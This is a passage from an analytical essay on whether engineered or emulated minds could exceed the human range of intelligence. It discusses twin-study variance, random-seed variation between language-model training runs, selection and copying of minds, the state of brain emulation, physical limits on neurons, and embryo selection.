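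A more serious problem for Mitchell's explanation, at least for intelligence, is that the differences do not last. If chance had fixed them in the brain's wiring before birth, the twin who was ahead at ten should usually still be ahead at forty. The flies' differences did last. But Plomin and Kawakami report that unshared influences on cognitive ability contribute mostly to change from one age to the next, while genes account for most of the stability. Noise could still be responsible if it affected the brain's upkeep throughout life as well as its growth, for instance through new mutations or changes in which genes are active.

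Direct tests in people are a long way off. Hassan told Quanta Magazine (2020) that researchers can manipulate genes, environments and individual cells, but that it is much harder to manipulate random variation itself and prove that it causes a difference. The variation that twin studies leave unexplained is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the effect of chance in development. Chance probably accounts for some of that variation, but nobody knows how much.

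### The same network trained twice

This kind of experiment is easy with artificial networks, apart from the cost. A number called the seed determines a language model's random starting values and the random order of its training text. Researchers can change only the seed and see how different the resulting model is.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of small language models to go with five existing ones, which gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, and larger models consistently beat smaller ones, except on tests so hard that every model was guessing.

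The models did not give the same answers, though. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often two models agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Models that differed only in their seed scored about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25 per cent, they would give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. The models were about equally good overall but good at different questions, so chance had made them individuals without making them very unequal.

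Two of the fifty runs went badly wrong. Both were at the largest size and had sudden jumps in the loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. No run was unusually good by the same test. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) mentions a failure in a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, where two runs of one configuration succeeded and a third diverged, meaning that training broke down.

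Very little randomness seems to be enough to produce the usual spread between trained networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for sets of five models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the text varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added together, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the pattern suggests that training magnifies almost any small difference until it reaches a typical size, much as competition between neurons magnifies a small lead.

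### How large the spread is, and whether it shrinks

Chance differences between training runs can be small compared with the effect of changing the training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one configuration averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. Training first on an artificial language raised the three scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Each gain was more than three times the 0.5-point gap between the best and worst of the original runs.

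Model size also affects results much more than chance does. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) covers networks that learned from about 95 million descriptions of molecules, with five seeds for each model. Results varied by about 1 per cent between seeds, much less than they did between model sizes. More training improves results less dependably than greater size does. The models in *PolyPythias* learned a great deal early in training, but accuracy later dropped for a while at every size except the largest.

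Averages over many tests hide larger differences on single tests. In the experiment with the artificial language, scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points between seeds even without the preliminary stage, and adding that stage helped with some seeds and hurt with others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which remained large when every run saw the text in the same order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that when finished models were trained further for a particular purpose, the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

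Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assigned to each next word. During training, the models quickly became more alike, then drew apart. All but the smaller models then slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. Models of all sizes agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and those that carry most of the meaning.

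This is evidence that larger models settle on more similar predictions, but other results do not fit a steady decline in the spread as models grow. The 410-million-parameter models in *PolyPythias* were the least consistent of the five sizes, mainly because of the two failed runs, and *Physics of Language Models* found its large differences in models three times that size. There is little evidence beyond a few billion parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* points out that even between 1 and 8 billion, studies that compare training methods rarely repeat a run with an independent seed. The leading models are much larger, and training one twice just to measure the spread would be very expensive.

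### What an engineered process has to inherit

Artificial growth would probably produce some variation, as does any process that magnifies small random differences, whether in cells or on chips. Programmers can avoid some of this variation in software, because a computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed formula. If they reuse the seed and keep the arithmetic in the same order, they get the same mind every time. A simulation of human growth could work the same way. Reusing a seed removes the variation but doesn't ensure a good result.

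There is no reason to expect systems built to one design to vary as much as people do. Much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences, which engineers could remove by using one genome. They could then try to reduce the rest. The worm's motor neurons suggest that growth can keep important wiring fairly constant, and engineers could look for changes that make failed training runs rarer. The systems might still vary about as much as identical twins do, so Premise 2 is true only in a weaker form than the inheritance argument needs.

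The human average does not carry over either, unless the engineers copy everything that produces it. Individual ability can be written as

*X* = *μ* + *ε*,

where *μ* is the average for a given design and upbringing and *ε* is the individual's luck. Experiments with seeds measure the spread of *ε*. Making the model larger or changing its training moves *μ*, as it did in the experiments above. Twin studies cannot reveal where *μ* has to be, because a correlation stays the same when everyone's score rises by the same amount. If every twin in those studies had been 50 points more able, the correlations would still have been 0.85 and 0.58.

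## Whether variation sets a ceiling when minds can be selected and copied

Even if human-like minds vary as people do, that variation alone is no reason to expect them to stay within the human range, contrary to Premise 3. If luck makes some minds worse than the average for their design, it makes others better, and anyone who can make many minds can keep the best.

If engineers make *k* human-like minds, *N* people are alive, and both groups vary in the same way, then every mind is equally likely to be the most able. The chance that the most able mind is a machine is therefore *k*/(*N* + *k*). With a billion machines and eight billion people, that is one in nine, whatever the shape of the distribution, so Premise 3 cannot be strictly true. But a machine only slightly more able than the most able person is not far above human level, so it matters how far ahead selection can get.

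### The best of many draws

Assume that ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*. The expected lead of the best of *n* minds over the average is then at most

*σ*√(2 ln *n*),

and in practice a little less. This grows very slowly. The table gives the actual values, first in standard deviations and then in IQ points, with the usual average of 100 and standard deviation of 15. The last column is for minds that share one genome and one upbringing and differ only by chance. Twin studies suggest a standard deviation of at most about 8 to 9.5 points for them.

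| Number of minds | Expected lead of the best | IQ of the best, full human variation | IQ of the best, chance variation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2*σ* | 149 | 126–131 |
| 1 million | 4.9*σ* | 173 | 139–146 |
| 1 billion | 6.1*σ* | 191 | 149–158 |

With full human variation, the best of a thousand draws is 49 points above the average. Increasing the number of draws to a million adds 24 points, and increasing it to a billion adds another 18. Doubling the original 49-point lead would take more than ten billion draws. Parents who choose among embryos face the same diminishing returns, with far fewer to choose from.

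Premise 3 is strongest in the last column. By the same arithmetic, the ablest of the eight billion people alive should have an IQ in the mid-190s. A billion machines with an average genome and upbringing would probably not include one as able as that person. Engineers could start from a better genome or upbringing, but then they would be raising the average as well as selecting.

These figures also hold only for a perfect test. If the test used to pick the winner correlates with real ability at only 0.5, the expected gain is half as large.

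The IQ figures mean less towards the bottom of the table. Test makers give a test to a sample of people, rank the results and fit the ranks to a bell curve, so an IQ score indicates how rare a result is. A score of 191 means roughly one person in one and a half billion, and no test maker has a sample anywhere near that size. An IQ of 250 would mean one person in about 10<sup>23</sup>, but only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. The scale also doesn't measure how much more a mind can do. Someone with an IQ of 180 is not twice as able as someone with an IQ of 90, and nobody knows what problems a person with an IQ of 250 could solve.

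Selection alone can therefore produce exceptional minds, but it is unlikely to produce minds far above human level. That requires shifting the whole distribution until an ordinary mind of the new design outperforms the best mind of the old design.

### How wide the human range is

If the range of human intelligence were narrow, a small shift would be enough to exceed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it is narrow, with the "village idiot" and Einstein close together on the scale of possible minds. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide, at least compared with the space below it. On most tasks, some people fail completely, and the best are often many times better than the mediocre. William Shockley found in 1957 that the leading researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam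 mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

Chess ratings give a cleaner measure of the human range, running from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,800 for a world champion. With a gap of 2,000 points, the usual rating formula predicts that the beginner would score about one point in 100,000 games. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from 1,300 to 2,800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

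Some of this evidence is weak. Productivity depends on training, motivation and luck as well as ability, and AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples of machine progress are board games. The evidence also doesn't show how far above human level possible minds extend. Chess programs kept improving past a rating of 2,800, but nobody could have inferred that from the spread of human players.

People's brains are nearly identical in design yet differ enormously in ability, but this does not show that a few small changes would produce a mind well beyond Einstein's. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that the smartest people may be better instances of the same design, not examples of a better design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. Mending a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon, because nearly all the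 design work is already in the car, but building a rocket car from scratch would take far longer.

Grace suggests that harmful mutations could explain much of the variation in human intelligence. New mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes the harmful ones only gradually, so some variation would persist no matter how hard it was to improve the brain's underlying design.

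Her suggestion also provides premise 3 with something it otherwise lacks, which is a reason for a ceiling. Suppose, as a toy model, that minds have random numbers of equally harmful faults, with an average of *λ* (a Poisson distribution). The standard deviation of the number of faults is √*λ*. A mind with no faults at all has *λ* fewer than average, which puts it

*λ* / √*λ* = √*λ*

standard deviations above the average. No instance of the design could do better. With an average of 25 faults, the ceiling is 5 standard deviations up, and with 100 faults it is 10.

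Selection would hardly ever reach such a ceiling. Chance produces a mind without faults with probability *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, or about once in 70 billion draws when the average number of faults, *λ*, is 25. Someone who could find and repair the faults would do much better than someone who kept drawing. Real faults differ in size and interact, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the example shows that a design can have a true upper limit that is still well above anyone who has ever lived.

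### What copying adds

Nobody can duplicate a person, even by cloning. A clone would have the same genes as the original but not the same learning or chance events in development, so a clone of an exceptional person would on average be less exceptional. Breeding has the same limitation, as Hassan's team found when they bred from their straightest-walking flies.

A copy of a finished program includes all the effects of luck and learning on the original. Engineers could therefore grow or train a thousand minds, pick the best, and run as many copies of it as their computers could hold.

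Selecting and copying the best member of a population raises the average to that member's level, but it does not raise the maximum. A million copies of the best mathematician would be a remarkable workforce, but none would be a better mathematician than the original. The section after next covers other advantages of digital hardware, such as faster and larger machines.

### Brain emulation as a test case

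A brain emulation is the clearest example of a human-like mind that people could copy. It would come from someone who grew up in the ordinary way, so it would satisfy premise 1 even under the strictest reading.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out how to emulate a brain. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside the brain, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

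The roadmap has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice. The experts at a 2007 workshop agreed on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
2. **Translation.** Software corrects distortions in the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies the types of cell. It then estimates how strongly each connection acts and enters everything in a database.
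3. **Simulation.** A computer applies rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, while the model exchanges signals with a simulated body and surroundings.

Researchers would first scan and emulate a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, then an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, to check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

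Brain emulation depends on an assumption called scale separation, which is that below some level of detail, the brain's workings affect what it does only in ways that a simple rule can summarise. If no such level exists, emulation fails. Most of the workshop's experts expected to need a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell. Hiesinger's view that every molecule matters would put the level so low that emulation would be impossible in practice.

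### How far the work has got

Nobody has yet emulated any animal by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues. Their minimum requirements include a complete and checked wiring map, diverse types of cell, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals. No existing model scores well on all of these. Even the worm simulation BAAIWorm, which connects a brain, a body and an environment, includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026).

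Mapping has advanced most. Researchers have complete wiring maps of several worms and adult fruit flies. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and budgets $100 billion to map a whole human brain.

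Computing power is less of an obstacle. In November 2025, Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It models a resting state and draws on general databases of mouse cells and connections, so it does not copy any particular mouse. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. *CerebroSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, cites an earlier model that ran 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips. But a model with that many neurons would not be a copy of a particular person's brain unless its connections also matched.

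Fruit flies are the best test so far of whether copying a brain's wiring also copies its abilities. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of about 140,000 neurons sent commands through a few hand-chosen neurons to controllers trained to imitate walking flies. The model largely lacked learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, acknowledged in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

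Such videos warrant caution. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and other colleagues connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained another network to link the two. The result walked very much like a fly. A worm's brain has nothing to do with walking on six legs, so the realistic behaviour must have come from the training.

Two later experiments used the fly's wiring without training it. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) ran 172,433 neurons in a simulated body. In arenas with walls, the simulated flies reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections per neuron the same, the figure fell to 18 per cent. Weakening certain synapses, as learning does, made the flies avoid an odour they had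 previously approached.

A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, simulated the wiring of one female and one male fly. Both extended the proboscis (feeding tube) in response to sugar and resisted when a leg was pushed. But neither could stand, coordinate its six legs or fly stably without added controllers. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt a published navigation experiment, apparently the one by Minnick and colleagues, and found that the flies navigated by a hand-written steering rule. The network supplied only one input to that rule, a number for how attractive the odour was.

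A wiring map captures real reflexes but not yet a whole fly, let alone what one particular fly has learned. It shows which neurons connect but gives little information about how strongly or quickly they act on each other. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of such data as a more basic limit than hardware, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation worldwide. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on them, along with questions about its feasibility. A model trained to match recordings may be a simulation rather than an emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as inevitable but probably a few decades away.

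### Which limits an emulation keeps

A successful emulation would begin with the abilities and failings of the person scanned. It would share any limits that the brain's organisation places on how much a person can hold in mind or how quickly a skill improves with practice. It would still have to study a new subject to learn it.

| Limit on a person | What happens in an emulation |
|---|---|
| Organisation of the brain, learning rules | Stays until someone changes it |
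| Knowledge and skills | The same as the original's at first |
| Number of practice hours needed | Stays, but copies made afterwards share the result |
| Speed of thought | Depends on the computer |
| One body, one life | Goes, since others can copy and store the program |
| Size of the skull, energy from food | Goes, but extra neurons would need useful connections |

An emulation would not automatically be faster than a brain, although speed is the limit people most often expect it to escape. The mouse model ran 32 times slower than a mouse. An emulation runs faster than a brain only when the computer has more processing power than it needs to match the brain's speed.

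Copying is also limited because copies that learn different things develop different connections, and there is no obvious way to merge the copies again. They could still teach each other, but only in the ways people do.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attributes the power of an uploaded person to "fast, self-modified cognition", which combines two very different abilities. Better hardware can speed up a mind without anyone understanding how that mind works, but self-modification requires knowing what to change.

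### Copying the ablest few

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulation since the 1990s, describes a future that relies only on copying and speed. In it, employers would choose the few most able emulations, make many copies of them and run them faster than human brains. Sandberg and Bostrom cite his work when they write that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact.

It doesn't take much for such a workforce to pass what most people would call human level. To compare it with the ten-year team of experts that Genewein and colleagues set as the standard for superintelligence, take 30,000 copies of a single expert, each running at ten times human speed. In one year they would put in

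30,000 × 10 × 1 = 300,000

years of work, as much as 30,000 human experts manage in ten years. If the original was the best of a million, the copies should do the work better as well. A group like this might meet the standard even though none of its members was more intelligent than the person who had walked into the scanner.

A workforce of copied minds would be less impressive than the arithmetic suggests. Copies of one person have the same blind spots, so a problem that defeats one may defeat them all. Ordinary experts differ, which helps when nobody knows which approach will work. Employers could reduce this problem by copying a few hundred different people. Experiments on cells or materials would still take just as long, however fast the experimenters think. Some problems may also need an idea that no human-like mind would have, and adding workers would not help with those.

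The scenario nevertheless shows that premise 3, even if it were true of every individual, would limit only the quality of each mind, not how many there are or how fast they run. Whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence is a separate question.

### Byrnes and the problem of improving a copied design

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, expects the individual minds to be better too. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he predicts that AIs running the brain's algorithms on chips would be more numerous than people, more experienced, faster and "more competent in every way". He points to the wide variation in people's ability to do science and technology, and says even the best scientists and engineers are not "anywhere remotely close" to what such AIs could do.

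Byrnes thinks that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume runs learning algorithms that start out more or less random, much like an untrained neural network, and that the rest supplies drives and reflexes. Engineers who understood these algorithms could write them as a program and let it learn, which he prefers to copying an adult brain.

The variation in human ability only weakly supports his prediction, because Grace's explanation fits it equally well. If the best scientists are people whose brains have unusually few faults, they could be close to the limit of the human brain's design. The claims about numbers, experience and speed are much safer, since they follow from running the mind as software. His claim that the mind would also be more competent in other ways depends on someone improving the algorithm, or at least showing that it works better at a larger size.

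A defender of the inheritance argument can reply that people who copy a design don't thereby learn how to improve it. Sandberg and Bostrom don't make this argument themselves, but they provide some support for it. One of their main hypotheses is that emulating a brain requires little understanding of it as a whole. Researchers would need to know only its parts and the rules by which they affect each other, and could know all of that "without gaining an insight into how these produce (say) consciousness or intelligence". The makers of an emulation might then be no closer to an extendible method than parents are.

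The reply is much stronger against emulation than against Byrnes. His route starts by working out what the algorithms do, and people who knew that would have some idea of which parts to enlarge or change. The reply also depends on the makers of an emulation staying ignorant of how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience, since a researcher could run the same mind with and without a change and compare the results.

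Copying makes such comparisons much easier. Suppose that a change to the brain raises IQ by 3 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual threshold of significance, a researcher would need about 390 ordinary people in each group, because people's scores vary so much. Copies start out identical, so their scores would differ only through error in the test. If that error accounts for a tenth of the usual variance, about 40 copies per group would be enough. The researcher could also alter an adult mind directly and undo the change if it did harm, though doing this to a person, even an emulated one, would raise ethical objections.

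Copying also gets around the diminishing returns of selection. Imagine making a thousand slightly altered copies of a mind, keeping the best, and then altering a thousand copies of that one. If the alterations change ability by an amount with average −*h* and standard deviation *s*, each round gains about

3.2*s* − *h*.

Alterations will usually be harmful on average, because a random change to a working machine tends to break something. But the method makes progress as long as the average harm, *h*, is less than 3.2 times *s*. If *h* were zero, ten rounds using 10,000 minds in total would gain about 32*s*, whereas choosing once among 10,000 minds gains about 3.9*s*.

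These gains would not continue for ever. Early rounds might mostly repair faults, which would bring a mind closer to the ceiling of its design but not past it. Going further would require alterations that improve the design itself, and those may be rare or need many changes at once. Each round also depends on a test that identifies the best copy. Mathematical proofs are often easier to check than to find, so people could keep choosing between minds much better at mathematics than their own. In fields where the only test is human opinion, selection would favour whatever impressed the judges.

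## How far brains made of neurons could be improved

An intelligence far above human level would need a different substrate only if living neurons could not support it. Physics limits how fast neurons can work, how small they can be, and how well large numbers of them can stay connected. The science writer Douglas Fox surveyed these limits in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The neuroscientists he interviewed knew a good deal about each limit, but apparently nobody had asked whether the limits together restrict how intelligent a brain can be.

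### Speed and noise

A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse along its axon, a long fibre that connects it to other cells. Each pulse lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron cannot fire much more than a thousand times a second, and most fire far less often. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites an estimate that the brain's energy supply can support an average of about seven pulses a second per axon.

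Pulses also take time to travel. The fastest axons cross the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 1 to 5 milliseconds, and thin ones are much slower. Thickening an axon helps, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and makes its pulses only about 40 per cent faster. That fits a simple rule:

speed ∝ √width.

Doubling the speed of signals in an axon without myelin, a fatty insulation, takes four times the width and four times the energy. It also takes 16 times the space, because an axon's cross-section grows with the square of its width. Axons wrapped in myelin are faster and use less energy, and large brains rely on them more, but they are bulky.

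Smaller neurons, packed more closely, would shorten the distances signals travel, but noise limits how small neurons can usefully be. Neurons produce pulses by opening ion channels, which are protein gates in the cell membrane, and heat alone makes these gates open and close at random. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that a stray opening does no harm in an ordinary axon because the channel closes before many ions get in. In a much thinner axon, one stray opening would often set off a false pulse.

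The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer ion channels would be less noisy but would take more energy to open and close.

Breeding and surgery cannot remove these limits, so a living brain could perhaps think somewhat faster than ours, but not a thousand times faster. A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would therefore need a different substrate. His other two forms, collective and quality superintelligence, depend more on how many neurons a brain can use and how well it uses them.

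### Food, heat and birth

Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *In the Light of Evolution*, describes how her laboratory counted the cells in whole brains by turning the tissue into a suspension of loose nuclei. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. They use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, or 516 in total, a quarter of the energy the body uses. Energy use per neuron is about the same in mice, monkeys and people, so a brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons.

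Energy severely limits how many neurons a wild ape can have. Great apes have perhaps 20 to 40 billion neurons and may have to forage for eight hours a day. Going from an orangutan-sized brain to a human one added about 60 billion neurons and 360 kilocalories a day, and Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could meet this need only because they learned to cook. Energy is hardly a limit for people with plenty of food. Doubling the number of neurons in a human brain would require another 516 kilocalories a day, about as much as a large sandwich. A brain with ten times as many neurons as a human's would use about 5,200 a day, which a professional cyclist can eat during a hard race.

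All this energy ends up as heat. Hofman puts the brain's output at about 15 watts, and Herculano-Houzel's figure works out to 25 watts. Blood carries the heat away, so a larger brain would need faster blood flow or cooler blood. Hofman cites a 1995 analysis by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, which found that heat and energy alone were unlikely to constrain the brain until it reached at least ten times its present size.

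Much of the human brain's growth happens after birth, when it is no longer limited by the size of the mother's pelvis, the limit people mention most often. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* attributes the size of the human brain mainly to a fast rate of growth that other primates have only in the womb but human infants sustain for longer. Changes to a few genetic regulators were enough to cause this. Extending the growth further would not have to enlarge a newborn's head, though it would probably lengthen childhood. Caesarean sections also allow the delivery of babies whose heads are too large for the pelvis.

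### Wiring and the best size for a brain

If every one of *U* units in a brain had its own connection to every other, the number of connections would be

*C* = *U*(*U* − 1).

If every unit in a network connected directly to every other, ten units would need 90 connections and a hundred would need 9,900. Brains avoid this growth by connecting neurons mostly to their neighbours. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, enough for a signal to get between any two modules in about two steps.

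As primate brains get larger, white matter, the tissue that contains the long-distance axons, takes up a greater share of them. It makes up 9 per cent of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35 per cent in a human. On the same trend, it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the size of ours. A growing share of any added tissue would be white matter, and its axons would be longer and take more time to carry signals.

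Hofman used such trends to estimate the best size for a brain. He extended the growth curves for the cortex and its white matter to larger brains and subtracted both from the total, which left the space for everything else, such as the cerebellum and brain stem. That space grows until the brain reaches about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times its present size. It then shrinks, reaching zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres. Hofman takes the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity.

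Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much information a brain could process per second, given its connections and the speed of its axons. The rate peaked in a brain about twice the size of ours, and the human brain was already within 20 to 30 per cent of that peak. If that is right, the best possible brain of this type would process only 25 to 43 per cent more information per second than an ordinary human brain.

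I doubt that either estimate deserves much weight as a ceiling. No living primate has a brain larger than ours, so Hofman's curves extrapolate far beyond his data. It is also unclear why a brain's power should peak at the size that leaves the most room for the cerebellum. The result also depends heavily on how fast white matter grows. In Hofman's data, it increases with brain volume to the power of 1.24. Herculano-Houzel predicts and finds an exponent of about 1.11 relative to the number of cortical neurons, which in primates rises almost in proportion to volume. Using her exponent in Hofman's calculation, starting from the proportions of the human brain, moves the peak from two or three times the present size to more than ten times.

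Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts also suggest that a larger brain could be much more able. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and she thinks our abilities may come simply from that number. She predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, about a third of our number. A 3.65-kilogram brain built to the same rules would have 212 billion, two and a half times as many as ours. On this view, a person with a brain of about Hofman's best size might be almost as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. On Cochrane's model, though, such a person would be slightly quicker than average.

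The evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth. The link between neurons and intelligence rests on comparisons between species that differ in many other ways. Chimpanzees, for example, also lack language and schools. Laughlin told Fox that he doubts there is any hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

### Which limits come from neurons and which from bodies

Most of these limits exist because the brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on the energy the body can supply and be light enough for the neck to carry. Only a few would also apply to neurons outside a body.

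| Limit | Figure | Where it comes from | Could a living brain escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of pulses | 40% faster for twice the energy | Neurons | Only slightly |
| Width of axons | At least 150–200 nanometres | Neurons | No |
| Average firing rate | About 7 pulses a second | Mostly the energy supply | Partly |
| Energy | 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons | Food | Yes |
| Heat | 15–25 watts | Blood flow | Up to about ten times the present size |
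| Growth of wiring | 35% of the brain, half at twice the size | Neurons and their layout | Perhaps, with another layout |
| Birth | Width of the pelvis | Body | Yes |

Layout can greatly affect how heavy a brain with a given number of neurons must be. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains gain more of them, whereas in primates most stay small. A rodent with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human. A biologist who had studied only rodents could therefore have measured every limit in the table correctly and still wrongly concluded that nothing made of neurons could be as intelligent as a person.

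Fox also reports a reason to think there are no more such improvements to find. According to the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals. When separate lineages evolve the same solution, it is probably a good one. However, animals have faced these tasks for hundreds of millions of years, and none has had nearly as long to evolve a good circuit for algebra.

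*The Limits of Intelligence*, a forum post about Fox's article, points out that some of his arguments concern how clever an animal could have evolved to be, and people might be able to make themselves cleverer than that. A brain that did not have to fit in a head could be ten times as wide as ours, with a thousand times the volume, and its fastest fibres would still carry signals across it in 10 to 50 milliseconds. Its distant parts could not work together as closely as ours do, so it might think more like a large group of people than like one person. Keeping it alive would be very difficult, and nobody knows how to build one. But the known limits of neurons do not rule it out, so they do not support the strongest claim about substrates, that no arrangement of living neurons could be far more intelligent than a person.

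### Why people are not already cleverer

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that evolution has not made people smarter because improving one mental ability usually worsens another. For example, someone who concentrates very hard on one thing misses what is happening at the edge of view, and a person who never forgot anything would also keep unwanted memories. On this account, people are near a compromise that suited our ancestors, and a drug or gene that improves one ability will often damage another.

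That is a good reason to distrust simple enhancements, but it does not fit the differences between people very well. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, notes that essentially all narrow mental abilities correlate positively, so someone who is better than average at mathematics is probably better than average with words too. If people differed mainly in where they stood on trade-offs, some of these correlations should be negative. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, genetic variants associated with higher intelligence also tend to be associated with less disease. This fits Grace's suggestion that the most able people have fewer faults, although trade-offs might still appear in people far more able than anyone tested so far.

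In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg argue that anyone who proposes to improve on the human body should first explain why evolution has not already made the change. They accept three kinds of explanation. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution may have favoured reproduction over something we value more, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change by small steps. Without such an explanation, the proposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback.

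A change to the brain could be an improvement that evolution missed if conditions have changed since the brain evolved, or if evolution did not select for the ability in question. A larger brain fairly easily meets the first condition. It needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but for many people food is now less scarce and birth is safer. Thinner axons meet neither condition, because random noise in ion channels is as much of a problem now as it was then. Abstract reasoning may meet the second, since being able to prove theorems probably did little to increase the number of descendants a person had.

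### Choosing among embryos

Genetics offers a way to raise intelligence without knowing how the brain works. Thousands of genetic variants are each weakly associated with test scores. Adding up these associations gives a polygenic score, a prediction of someone's ability from DNA alone. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest score.

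Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much selecting embryos might raise IQ. They assumed that the relevant differences between a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls conservative. The best of ten embryos would then be 11.5 points above a random one on average.

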